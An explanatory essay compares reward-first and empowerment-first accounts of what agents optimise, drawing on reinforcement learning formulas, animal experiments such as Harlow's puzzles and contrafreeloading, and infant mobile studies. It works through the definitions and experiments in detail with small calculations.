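# Empowerment or reward: which comes first in what agents optimise, and what infants show

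## What reward and empowerment mean, and what the two accounts claim

Researchers in psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence use two quantities, reward and empowerment, to explain why agents act as they do. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a rat, a baby or a program that plays a video game. Reward measures how good the present moment is for the agent, and empowerment measures how much the agent could change about its own future. The two often rise together, since an animal that can climb and open things will usually eat better, which is a large part of why researchers disagree about which comes first. Some hold that a general drive to gain influence over the world is basic and the wish for food, money or standing grew out of it. Others hold that agents pursue rewards, and seek influence because it is itself rewarding or because it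 helps them get other rewards.

### How a reinforcement learner works

Reward has its most exact meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from the consequences of its actions. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent observes its situation (the "state") and picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number, the reward signal. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. It has to try things and keep track of what followed. Its rule for picking actions is its policy, and it is looking for the policy that brings the most reward over time. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that objective as

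J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all the ways events might unfold under that policy. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count for less.

The sum is the difficult part, because an action may bring reward only many steps later. Many learners handle this by keeping a value estimate, a running guess of how much reward is still to come. Suppose a hungry mouse walks through a blue door, which gives no reward itself, and then eats a lump of sugar, which gives a reward of 1. The mouse moves each estimate halfway towards what it has just experienced, with γ at 0.9. On the first run the estimate for eating rises from 0 to 0.5. The estimate for the door stays at 0, because the mouse did not yet expect any reward beyond it. On the second run the mouse already values eating at 0.5, so the door's estimate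 rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. After many runs the estimate for eating settles at 1 and the estimate for the door at 0.9.

In this example, sweetness is a primary reward because it is rewarding without any learning. The door has become a secondary reward because it predicts a primary one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis match the parts of the algorithm to psychology in this way. The reward function, which evolution built into animals and a designer writes for a program, supplies the primary rewards. The learned value estimates are the basis of the secondary rewards.

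They also distinguish a reward from a reward signal, though everyday speech treats them as the same thing. Psychologists usually use "reward" to mean an object, such as sugar, given to an animal to encourage some behaviour. The reward signal arises inside the animal and depends on more than the object. Food produces a different signal in a hungry animal than in a full one. A signal can also arise without any object. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed generating reward whenever an agent's predictions improve, which makes the agent behave as if it were curious. The learning algorithm works the same way whatever produces the signal, so reward in reinforcement learning isn't limited to food, money or points, and can also be a measure of the agent's own influence.

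### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced such a measure in 2005. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, one of the first papers on it, defines empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of the agent's "actuation channel". It helps to think of a telephone line. The agent feeds actions in at one end, the world carries them faithfully or garbles them, and the agent reads the result at the other end. The more reliably different actions show up as different results, the more influence the agent has. In the one-step form:

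𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

The small s is the state the agent is in now. A is its action, which the formula treats as a random draw, and p(a) is the list of probabilities for that draw. S′ is the state that follows. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the action reveals about the next state, and it is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

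H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. H(S′ | s) is the uncertainty about the next state for someone who does not know which action the agent took, and H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. "Max" means the highest result across all possible ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel.

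Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe a simple maze. The agent stands on a grid and has five actions: stay, or move one square north, south, east or west. Every action has exactly one outcome, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different squares the agent can reach with one action. In the middle of a room that number is five, so empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it was, just as staying does. That leaves three distinct outcomes, so empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

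The corner also shows why the maximum is needed. An agent that chose its five actions equally often would stay put three-fifths of the time, and the mutual information would be only 1.37 bits. To reach the full 1.58 bits, it has to choose each of the two moves that work a third of the time, so that all three outcomes are equally likely.

An unreliable switch gives its user less influence. A switch that always works can turn a light on or off, which gives its user 1 bit of influence. If the light instead does the opposite of the switch's setting a quarter of the time, at random, someone who doesn't know the setting is still uncertain by 1 bit about the light, while someone who does know it is uncertain by 0.81 bits. The difference is about 0.19 bits, so a switch that works three times in four gives less than a fifth of the influence of a reliable one.

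A dial with random results is the limiting case. Suppose it has ten settings, and turning it to any of them displays a whole number from one to ten, each equally likely. The display has an entropy of 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten outcomes, but knowing the setting removes none of that uncertainty, so empowerment over the display is 0 bits.

The dial shows how empowerment differs from some related objectives. An agent that sought high state entropy, meaning variety in the situations it visits, would tend to turn the dial. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar problem for information gain, the reduction of an agent's uncertainty about how the world works. Systems that seek it can get stuck watching static on a "noisy TV". The objection holds for crude versions, which count every surprise as information, but an agent that counted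 only real improvements in its model of the dial would stop turning it after learning that the results are random. An agent that sought empowerment and already knew how the dial worked would have no reason to turn it.

One-step empowerment ignores later effects, so researchers usually look several steps ahead and treat a whole sequence of actions as the input. Over two steps, an agent in the middle of a large room has 25 possible sequences but can end on only 13 squares, so its empowerment is 3.70 bits. In the corner it can end on six squares, which gives 2.58 bits. These calculations are "open-loop", meaning that the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. In the closed-loop version, it can react to what it sees on the way. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the closed-loop version and notes that its value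 is never lower than the open-loop one, because the agent can still follow any fixed sequence. That paper also measures influence on future states, whereas the Hertfordshire group measured influence on the agent's later sensor readings, so changes the agent could never perceive did not count.

On every version, empowerment belongs to the situation and not to what the agent does in it. An agent in the middle of the room has 2.32 bits even if it is asleep. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, stress that the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum differs from how an empowerment-seeking agent acts. Such an agent works out what it could do from each place and heads for the places where it could do most. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, call empowerment in this sense potential empowerment,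 and they call the information that a particular set of behaviours sends into the future effective empowerment. The two are easy to confuse when watching a real animal or child. A toddler who flips a light switch forty times is exercising influence she already has, and her potential empowerment may not have changed since the second flip.

### The two accounts and the view between them

The empowerment-first account starts from the idea that many of the things organisms pursue give them more options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, give as examples the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. They suggest that a general drive towards options could guide an organism when it has no more specific drive. Over evolution, they add, the general drive may "crystallize" into specialised ones, which would make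 wanting money a special case of wanting influence.

A defender of the reward-first account can explain the bank balance in the same way as the blue door. Money has led to food, warmth and company so often that it has become a secondary reward. Influence in general could become rewarding in the same way. An agent with many needs will find that being able to do more things helps with most of them, and will come to want influence as a means of meeting them.

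On a middle view, influence is itself a primary reward, and the drive for it is innate, like hunger, the liking for sweetness and the avoidance of pain. An innate drive is a built-in contribution to the reward signal. Barto, Singh and Lewis do not discuss empowerment, but their argument about exploration and the manipulation of objects supports a view of this kind. They point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful, and conclude that evolution built in the motive for such behaviour. The middle view is a form of the reward-first account, because influence is one term in the reward signal. It shares the empowerment side's best point, that agents may seek influence before influence has ever got them anything, but it does not derive hunger and pain from the same drive.

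The inventors of empowerment are often closer to this middle view than the phrase "empowerment-first" suggests. Their 2005 title begins with "All Else Being Equal". In their 2008 paper, they look for a principle that operates "in absence of overwhelming imprinted drives". The hypothesis that Salge and colleagues state in their 2013 introduction has a similar condition, the absence of specific goals. But the 2008 paper also includes the stronger idea that specific tasks sit on top of the universal one "or ultimately emerge from" it.

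Experiments can separate some of these views more easily than others. If influence is only a learned means to reward, an agent should seek it only after it has led to reward, and should lose interest when it no longer does. An agent that works for control without such a history, and continues when it gains nothing else, would count against that view. It would not help choose between the middle view and the empowerment-first account, since both predict this behaviour. Choosing between those two requires evidence about where the specific drives come from.

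### Empowerment as a kind of reward

Much of the literature that favours empowerment describes it as a reward. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a "task-agnostic intrinsic reward". "Intrinsic" refers to intrinsic motivation, the tendency to do something for its own sake rather than for a separate payoff. Yiu and colleagues use the phrase "intrinsic reward signal", as does one of them, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in her philosophical paper *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*. That paper describes an agent that earns reward when its actions predict their outcomes, whatever the outcomes are otherwise worth.

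This is a literal description of how many of the programs work. Belikov sets out one recipe. Alongside the agent, the researcher trains a second model that sees the state before and the state after and guesses which action came between them. The agent's reward at each step is

r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

where q is the probability that the guessing model gives to the action the agent really took, and π is the probability with which the agent's policy would have chosen that action anyway. In the middle of the room, with all five actions equally likely, the guesser is always right, q is 1, π is one-fifth, and the reward is 2.32 bits. At the random dial the guesser can do no better than the base rate, so q equals π and the reward is zero. The average of this reward never exceeds the agent's true empowerment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then maximise it like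 any other number.

Ji and colleagues use a related method on a larger scale. One policy learns a set of skills, and they estimate a state's empowerment by the number of distinguishable skills the policy can carry out from it. A second policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where the estimate is high. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the trained agents made tools and built houses at night, when enemies appear.

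So the sentence "agents optimise empowerment, not reward" is false of these programs if "reward" means the reward signal, but true if it means food, points or anything else outside the agent's own influence. Yiu and Gopnik use the second meaning when they contrast empowerment with external reward. Barto and his co-authors doubt that this distinction is sharp. They argue that every reward signal arises inside the agent, and that rewards range along a continuum according to how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success. A disagreement about reward can therefore turn out to be about which rewards are innate.

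A planner with a good enough model of the world can also use empowerment as a score for comparing futures, without receiving it as a reward signal. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment directly from the known physics of a standard control problem, a pole hinged to the top of a moving cart. The program then pushed the cart towards states of higher empowerment. It had no explicit goal of keeping the pole upright and no rewards to learn from.

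The Crafter experiment raises a different difficulty for the view that empowerment is the basic drive. Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the contents of the agent's inventory. They deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst, because full control over one's health includes the ability to make it worse. That was a sensible engineering decision, but it meant they had already chosen what was worth influencing. The formula counts control over anything equally, so an animal with a bare drive for influence would also need something to steer it towards the parts of the world that matter. On the middle view, the other innate drives can do this. A defender of the empowerment-first account could answer that the animal's senses do it, since evolution had already shaped what the animal can perceive.

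### Four questions in one phrase

The claim that agents "fundamentally optimise" something can be about any of four questions: what evolution selected for, which signal drives learning within a life, what the grown agent wants, or which formula best describes its behaviour. The answers can differ for the same agent.

The two camps mostly agree about evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, and both influence and reward serve that end. Salge and colleagues, in the 2014 paper, use the biologists' distinction between ultimate and proximate causes. Curiosity exists because curious ancestors left more descendants on average, which is its ultimate cause, but the proximate cause of a curious act is the curiosity itself, which operates even where it now does harm. Barto and colleagues make the same separation mathematically, using a fitness function that scores a whole life and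 a distinct reward function from which the agent learns. So evidence that influence helped animals to survive is not yet evidence that any animal has a drive for influence, because several narrower drives could have produced the same benefit.

Which signal drives learning is a question about mechanism. Researchers can find a program's signal in its code, and in the Crafter agents it is an estimate of empowerment. With infants and monkeys, they have to infer the signal, usually from which actions the subjects learn to repeat.

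Even knowing which signal an agent learned from does not settle what it ends up wanting. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on how training shapes AI systems, gives the example of an agent rewarded for eating pizza. The essay calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. An agent that learned from reward need not be like that, and may simply have come to pursue pizza. The essay limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which strengthen or weaken the agent's tendencies directly and do not have it learn to predict how the world will respond. People plan with such predictions at least some of the time, so the argument applies to them only in part. Still, an agent that learned from either empowerment or reward could end up wanting something else. A program that learned from empowerment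 might come to want houses and tools, and a child who learned from food and approval might grow into an adult who wants influence for its own sake.

The question about formulas is the easiest to confuse with the others. Behaviour can fit a formula that no part of the agent computes, just as a thrown ball follows a parabola without solving an equation. In 2013 Salge and colleagues distinguished a strong hypothesis, that an agent really calculates its empowerment, from a weak one, that it acts "as if" it did or uses some approximation. They proposed only the weak one for living things, since the strong one would require an explanation of how an animal could do the calculation. The reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards, is also a claim about how goals can be described. So if empowerment predicts an animal's behaviour well, the animal may have a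 drive for influence, or it may have learned that influence brings reward. It may also just fear heights, like company and dislike being held down, each of which tends to keep its options open.

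## Monkeys, rats and children that work without needing to

In the mid-twentieth century, a leading form of the reward-first account held that animals act only to satisfy a few bodily needs. Psychologists then found that monkeys, rats and children would work when they did not need to. These findings are strong evidence against that theory, but weaker evidence that the animals wanted influence.

### Hull's drive-reduction theory

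The American psychologist Clark Hull set out the theory in 1943. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) lists the four needs he started from: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In Hull's theory, a need creates a drive, a state of arousal that makes the animal active, and whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward. If a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a pellet that makes it less hungry, it is therefore more likely to press the lever again.

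In Hull's theory, every other reward is rewarding only because of its link to these four needs. A sight or sound that regularly comes before food becomes a secondary reward, like the door in front of the mouse's sugar, and remains one only if food still follows it at least occasionally. So Hull could explain why an animal explores or handles objects if doing so had led to food or safety in the past. If those benefits stopped, the animal should lose interest.

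Bodily needs affect behaviour, sometimes at once. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes rats that learned to run down an alley for food while they were hungry. When the experimenter tested them without first depriving them of food, they slowed down before they could discover that the food was less satisfying. But reward doesn't always depend on need. Animals that are not hungry still prefer some foods to others, and will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain.

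The last two findings count against Hull but don't help the empowerment-first account, because it is possible to like sweet food without wanting influence. A reward-first theorist can accept both findings by dropping the claim that a reward must reduce a need.

### Puzzles, windows and lights

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, produced the best-known evidence that animals work for something other than food or water. In 1950 he, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave a mechanical puzzle to eight rhesus monkeys. A hook and a pin held down a hinged metal hasp, and the monkey had to undo them in the right order before it could lift the hasp, which had nothing underneath. For 12 days, four of the monkeys had the assembled puzzle in their cages, while the other four had the same parts already undone. The researchers gave no food or water for a solution, yet the monkeys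 with the assembled puzzle learned to open it without mistakes. When the researchers later put food in the puzzle, the monkeys did worse. They concluded that monkeys have a "strong and persistent manipulation drive".

Other animals worked for a view or a change of scene. Ryan and colleagues describe a 1930 experiment in which rats crossed an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar maze, though crossing increased their pain and satisfied no known need. In 1953 Robert Butler showed that monkeys would learn to tell objects apart when the only reward was a chance to look outside. In 1955 Melvin Marx and two colleagues measured how often rats pressed a bar in the dark, then made each press turn on a light, and found that the light worked as a reward.

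It is hard to tell from the window and light experiments whether the animals valued control or just what they saw. A rat that likes light has a reason to press the bar even if it doesn't care who turns the light on. To find out, an experimenter would need a second group of rats that got the same light at the same moments without causing it. Researchers later made this comparison with infants and moving mobiles.

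Harlow's puzzle is better evidence for influence, because opening the hasp revealed nothing and soon stopped being new, but it doesn't fully fit the empowerment formula. An agent that maximised potential empowerment would want the puzzle within reach but, like the toddler with her light switch, would gain nothing by working the fastenings again once it had mastered them. The monkeys seem to have enjoyed using or improving an ability, which is a slightly different motive.

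### Working for free food

In another set of experiments, animals could get the same food with or without work. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, reported that rats pressed a lever for pellets, and pigeons pecked a disc for grain, while identical food was freely available. Psychologists call this behaviour contrafreeloading. Neuringer concluded that producing food can be "its own reward".

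The lever and the dish differ in several ways, including how fast the food can arrive. In experiments published in 1970, Devendra Singh controlled for speed by using a box with two compartments. A rat had to press a bar for food in one compartment, while food came at the same overall rate in the other whatever the rat did. The rats preferred the side with the bar, and children who could get marbles either way also preferred to press. The children's choice is harder to interpret, since a child may press a bar because an adult seems to expect it.

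These results are hard to explain with Hull's theory, because both sources relieve hunger equally and one of them takes effort. The general idea of secondary reward accommodates them more easily, since every press still produced food and the lever therefore stayed associated with a primary reward. Glen Jensen, who had described the effect in 1963, found that rats with more practice at the lever used it more once free food was available, as we would expect if pressing were a learned habit. But habit cannot be the whole explanation, because animals without prior training also work for food when they could get it free.

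Not every laboratory found that rats prefer to work for food. Hothersall, Huey and Thatcher (1973), in *The preference of rats for free or response-produced food*, found that most of their rats preferred free food. In another experiment, only 3 of 25 hungry rats preferred to press a bar for food, and thirsty rats showed an even stronger preference for free water. Upbringing may also matter. Coburn and Tarte (1976), in *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats*, raised eight rats in either bare or stimulating surroundings for 39 days after weaning, then moved them into chambers with a lever and free pellets. The rats from bare surroundings quickly learned to press the lever and went on preferring earned food, while the others did not learn to press it at all. Eight rats is a very small sample, but if the result holds, pressing a lever appeals mainly to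 rats that have had little else to do, which a general drive for influence would not obviously predict.

Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997) reviewed this literature in *Free food or earned food?* and proposed that the animals are gathering information. In the wild, a good feeding place can fail without warning. An animal that occasionally tries a worse one will know whether to go there when the better one runs out, so some work that looks wasted is a sensible response to uncertainty. The proposed motive is close to information gain, although knowing that a second source works also gives an animal more control over whether it eats.

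According to the review, animals do less unnecessary work as they get hungrier and as the work gets harder, which suggests that when they are very hungry they value food more than whatever else they gain from working. They also work most when the earned food comes with a moderate amount of sensory change, and less when there is very little or a great deal. Empowerment alone does not predict this effect of sensory change, because a reliable lever gives the same control over food with or without an extra click or flash. *Free food or earned food?* concludes that contrafreeloading is compatible with reinforcement theory as long as the theory counts those sights and sounds as rewards. Other researchers proposed simpler causes, such as a rat's wariness of an unfamiliar food dish.

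### White's argument for effectance

By the late 1950s, Hull's defenders had several ways to explain why animals explore. One was that new things cause anxiety and exploring them relieves it. Ryan and colleagues point out that the obvious way to relieve that anxiety is to stay away. Frightening an animal generally makes it explore less, and Harlow's monkeys looked excited by new objects rather than afraid.

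In a 1959 paper, the Harvard psychologist Robert White disputed two other explanations. Against secondary reward, he could point out that exploration appears early in life and lasts a long time. If looking out of a window had become rewarding only through an association with food, a monkey that never got food for looking should eventually have stopped. Butler's monkeys were very slow to lose interest. A defender of secondary reward could reply that an animal's ordinary exploring is still sometimes rewarded, but this does not explain why the very young are so eager to explore.

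The other explanation was to add drives to Hull's list. Harlow proposed a manipulation drive, and colleagues proposed drives to explore, to look at things and to be active. White thought this stripped the word "drive" of its meaning. As Barto reports the argument, hunger comes from a deficit in the body, ends with a definite act such as eating, and rewards the animal when it falls. Curiosity comes from no such deficit and tends to fade gradually, and animals seem to seek out things that increase it. If boredom is a fall in the exploratory drive, Hull's rule implies that animals explore in order to become bored.

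White proposed that handling, looking and exploring all belong to one tendency. He called the motive effectance and the result competence, meaning the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. The philosopher Karl Groos had already written in 1901 that we want to know about effects and "to be ourselves the producers of effects".

White based much of his picture of the motive on infant play. A baby who is fed, dry and comfortable doesn't lie still. White used the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's notes on his own children, including a ten-month-old who dropped one object after another and varied where he let go. White described the feeling behind such play as that of having an influence on something. Deterding, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2026) stress that, for White, the child did not have to intend the particular influence, because an exploring child cannot know in advance what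 will happen. The baby also doesn't need to know that play will make it more capable, because becoming more capable is the ultimate cause of the play, not the proximate one.

White also thought that interest depends on "difference-in-sameness", something new in a familiar situation, and fades once there is nothing left to discover. This makes effectance closer to a wish to find out what one can do than to empowerment. Empowerment over a light switch does not wear off with use, but the pleasure White described would be mostly gone within an hour.

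He did not claim that effectance underlies hunger or pain either. He thought Hull's theory was incomplete rather than wrong, and wrote that the effectance urge fills "the spare waking time between episodes of homeostatic crisis". Half a century later, Klyubin and colleagues put a very similar condition on empowerment, that no strong specific drive is active. White therefore holds the middle view.

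A reward-first theorist can accept nearly all of this by treating the production of effects as a primary reward. White objected to drives in Hull's sense, but a reward signal does not have to come from a deficit, end in a definite act or reflect a reduction in anything. Barto and colleagues, who take this view of play and exploration, add that such rewards can create secondary rewards. For example, a monkey that enjoys working a latch could come to like the sound of the experimenter bringing it.

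However, this reply explains little if a theorist may add a new primary reward whenever an animal does something unexpected. It then has the same weakness as the lists of new drives, and critics of reward explanations call it circular. The reply becomes informative once it specifies which effects are rewarding and when they stop being rewarding. White made a start on this by saying that the pleasure depends on novelty.

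### The need for competence

White's idea survives mainly in self-determination theory, the theory of human motivation that Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1970s onwards. It grew partly out of experiments in which Deci paid people for doing something they already found interesting. Participants then did less of it in their free time if they saw the payment as a way of controlling them. Praise that made them feel capable did not have this effect. Deci and Ryan (2000) name three psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (belonging with others). They took the need for competence from White, and for a long time they used "competence" and "effectance" almost interchangeably.

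Deterding and colleagues reviewed the theory's main texts and found that they use one name for at least three different things. Effectance is noticing that one's action caused something, intended or not. Task performance is doing well at something one set out to do. Capacity growth is getting better. A player can enjoy a video game's explosions while playing badly, or win easily without improving, and players of very hard games report a satisfying sense of progress while losing repeatedly. The standard questionnaires mostly measure task performance, with items such as "I feel capable at what I do". Taken at face value, none of the widely used general ones has items on whether a person's actions had visible effects, which was White's original idea.

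A small mathematical model shows why the difference matters. Let s(t) be a person's success on attempt t, from 0 to 1, and C(t) the satisfaction of their need for competence. There are two candidate definitions:

C(t) = s(t)

C(t) = s(t) − s(t − 1)

The first definition equates satisfaction with present performance, and the second with improvement since the last attempt. Someone who scores 0.9 twice in a row gets a satisfaction of 0.9 from the repeat attempt under the first definition and 0 under the second. Someone who goes from 0.2 to 0.5 gets 0.5 and 0.3. People who wanted performance would choose the easiest task, whereas people who wanted improvement would choose the hardest task they could learn and move on when progress slowed. People report feeling more competent as tasks get easier, which fits the first definition, but they also freely choose games that repeatedly defeat them, which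 fits the second.

Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, tried to match each meaning to a reward formula from reinforcement learning. Their list of four meanings adds skill use, the satisfaction of having or taking an opportunity to use an ability. For effectance, they chose a formula that rewards an agent for changing the features of its surroundings that it can affect. The formula divides this reward by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the resulting state, so the same change is worth half as much on the fourth visit as on the first, which captures White's point about novelty.

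They matched empowerment to skill use instead. Their example program uses the guessing-model method from Belikov's survey, with whole skills in place of single actions, and they suggest that the same reward also encourages an agent to widen its range of skills. If the match is right, evidence for White's effectance is not necessarily evidence for empowerment, even though both are about influence.

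Lintunen and colleagues could not say how effectance, doing well at a chosen task and widening one's range of skills are related, or whether "competence" is one need or several. It is also unclear whether the different meanings require different mental mechanisms, since a single formula that rewards progress can fit more than one of them. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher order behavior* is more critical of needs and motives in general, and calls for psychologists to "unpack the black box" behind them. A "need for competence" that only restates the fact that people like to be competent would be no better an explanation than Harlow's manipulation drive.

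The formulas also show that an agent can enjoy its own effects only if it can distinguish them from changes that would have happened anyway. The verbal theory leaves this requirement unstated.

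## Infants who learn to move a mobile

A three-month-old baby cannot crawl or open anything, and has had little time to learn that making things happen brings food or comfort. If babies this young work to make things happen, and care whether they were the cause, their behaviour is hard to explain by experience alone. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s with mobiles hung above a crib.

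### The ribbon and the pillow

Carolyn Rovee (later Rovee-Collier) and D. T. Rovee introduced the best-known method in 1969. They ran a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile, so that the mobile moved whenever the baby kicked, and harder kicks moved it more. This gave the baby a contingency, a dependable relation between what it did and what happened next. In the usual procedure, which Sen and Gredebäck (2023) describe in a *Corrigendum* to their review of the method, a session lasts 15 minutes. For the first three minutes, the experimenter ties the ribbon to an empty stand to measure how much the baby kicks anyway. The experimenter then ties it to the mobile for nine minutes and back to the empty stand for the last three. Most researchers say that a baby has learned the contingency if it comes to kick at least one and a half times as much as it did in the first three minutes.

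Faster kicking alone proves little, because a moving toy might simply excite a baby. In 1972 the psychologist John S. Watson addressed this problem by comparing two groups. His two-month-olds lay on a pressure-sensitive pillow and could move a toy above the crib by turning their heads. Other infants, the "yoked" controls, saw a toy move regardless of what they did. According to Tauzin and Gergely's summary in *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution* (2021), the infants with control turned their heads significantly more, and smiled and cooed at the toy, while the yoked infants did nothing comparable. Hanuš and Mechthild Papoušek similarly let infants switch on a pattern of lights by turning their heads.

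*Dynamical systems model of development of the action differentiation in early infancy* (Fujihira and Taga, 2023) describes a later experiment by Watanabe and colleagues. Three-month-olds moved their arms more than before if their own movements drove the mobile, and less than before if another person drove it. Two-month-olds moved more in both cases. Watson's two-month-olds did tell the difference, so the age at which infants can do this seems to depend on which part of the body they have to use.

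These comparisons show that infants can detect their own control, but not that they value it. An ordinary reinforcement learner rewarded only by seeing the mobile move would also kick more when kicking moved it and less when it moved anyway. To show that control itself is rewarding, we need evidence that infants find something rewarding beyond the sight of the moving mobile.

### Gopnik's case for a drive for control

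Gopnik thinks several signs suggest that infants find control itself rewarding. She cites that they keep acting while barely looking at the result, that they vary their actions, and that they smile only when they cause the effect. In her paper with Yiu, she adds that they alternate kicking with stillness. Her view has support from Rovee-Collier, who wrote in 1979 that control over the consequences "seems to have become the reward". Gopnik uses these signs to support a wider thesis about how children learn causes.

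Gopnik reports that infants in the 1970s experiments went on kicking or turning their heads after they had stopped watching the mobile or the lights, apart from a brief glance to check that the action had worked. If the sight was the reward, they were getting little of it by then. A reward-first theorist could answer that the movement had become a habit. Habits can outlast the value of what they produce, and very young children seem especially prone to this. In *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (2019), Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues review experiments in which researchers changed how much children wanted an outcome. Children under about two performed an action no more often when it led to something they wanted than when it led to some unspecified effect. So a baby might keep turning its head for lights that no longer interest it.

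Habit cannot fully explain the behaviour, though, because something has to reward an action before it becomes a habit. The glances are also hard to explain by habit if Gopnik is right that the babies were checking, because an infant acting purely from habit would have no reason to check.

The variety of the infants' actions is weaker evidence. Gopnik writes that they tried different movements and observed the results, and did not simply converge on one that worked. But any reinforcement learner has to try variations to discover which works best, so the variety counts as evidence only if it persists after that. In one experiment reviewed by Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, three-month-olds could move the mobile only by bending or straightening a knee in a way they did not usually do. Within minutes they began to explore these movements, and with longer practice they performed them more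 efficiently. We would expect that narrowing from an agent that wants the mobile to move.

The smiles are the best evidence of the three. Watson's yoked infants also saw a moving toy, so its movement alone cannot explain why only the infants with control smiled and cooed. However, Tauzin and Gergely treat the smiles as social responses, and suggest that an infant takes a toy that reacts to it for another agent. In later experiments, robots or furry objects without human faces reacted to infants' sounds and movements and then turned towards one of two things. The infants looked where the object had turned, as they might follow a person's gaze, but did not do so if its earlier activity had been unrelated to their behaviour. On this reading, Watson's infants smiled because they enjoyed what seemed to be company. An innate liking for things that respond would be a fairly specific reward, and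 a useful one for a baby who depends on adults. It would make babies seek control over some things without making control in general the goal.

### Movement and stillness

The evidence on stillness comes from the most detailed of the mobile experiments. Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023), in *Meaning from movement and stillness*, tracked the mobile and the feet of 16 infants, aged three to four months, 100 times a second. The mobile hung still for the first two minutes. For the next two, an experimenter turned it, taking care not to match the baby's movements. Then ribbons connected one foot to a sensor, and a motor turned the mobile faster the more strongly the baby moved that foot. After up to six minutes, the experimenter detached the ribbons, and the mobile hung still for a final two minutes.

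While the experimenter ran the mobile, its speed was only weakly correlated with the speed of the baby's foot (0.24). With the ribbons on, the correlation was 0.73 in the first minute, higher than the 0.52 between the baby's own two feet. The babies took time to start kicking more. When the mobile first began to turn, they moved their feet 34% less than before, covering 6.07 metres a minute. They covered 6.42 metres in the first minute of control and an average of 10.12 metres in each baby's most active minute. After the ribbons came off, they still covered 10.30 metres a minute.

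Sloan and colleagues argue that these figures are evidence against the idea that the sight of the mobile rewards kicking, because the babies moved less when it first turned and did not slow down when it stopped. But the rise in movement is smaller than it looks. A 34% drop to 6.07 metres a minute implies that they covered about 9.2 metres a minute before the mobile ever turned, so their average peak was only about a tenth higher than that. Picking each baby's most active minute also guarantees a high figure, since activity varies anyway. All the babies went through the phases in the same order, so some of the late kicking may have been growing restlessness.

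Infants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Among those whose activity reached the usual threshold for learning, some had their sharpest increase early (an average increase of 281%), others midway (175%) and others late (151%). One boy, infant 104, suddenly sped up after about 95 seconds and doubled his activity within a minute. A girl, infant 120, was still speeding up gradually after six minutes. The traditional measure would have classed both simply as having learned.

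Infant 104 is also the clearest example of alternating between moving and pausing. In his first minute of control, he moved for an average of 3.2 seconds at a time and then stopped for 3.5. Across all the infants, the median movement lasted 3.21 seconds and the median pause 2.32. Sloan and colleagues think the pauses were informative, because a baby who never stopped kicking could not rule out that something else was driving the mobile. Yiu and colleagues call the alternation a strategy that would increase empowerment but reduce immediate reward.

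A small calculation shows what they may mean. Suppose that the baby is always either kicking or still, and that the mobile moves exactly when the baby kicks. The information passing from the baby's behaviour to the mobile is then the entropy of the split between kicking and stillness. It is 0 bits for a baby who never stops kicking and 1 bit, the maximum, for one who kicks half the time. It is almost exactly 1 bit for Infant 104's first minute and about 0.98 bits for the medians of the whole group.

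But this is effective empowerment, the influence a baby actually exercises. A baby's potential empowerment is 1 bit whether it kicks or sleeps, so a drive for potential empowerment gives it no reason to alternate. And once infant 104 seemed to have discovered his control, he moved almost continuously. If he was moving 90% of the time, he was sending only 0.47 bits on this crude measure, when we might expect him to exercise his influence most. A finer measure might give a higher figure, since the mobile's speed varied with the speed of his kicks.

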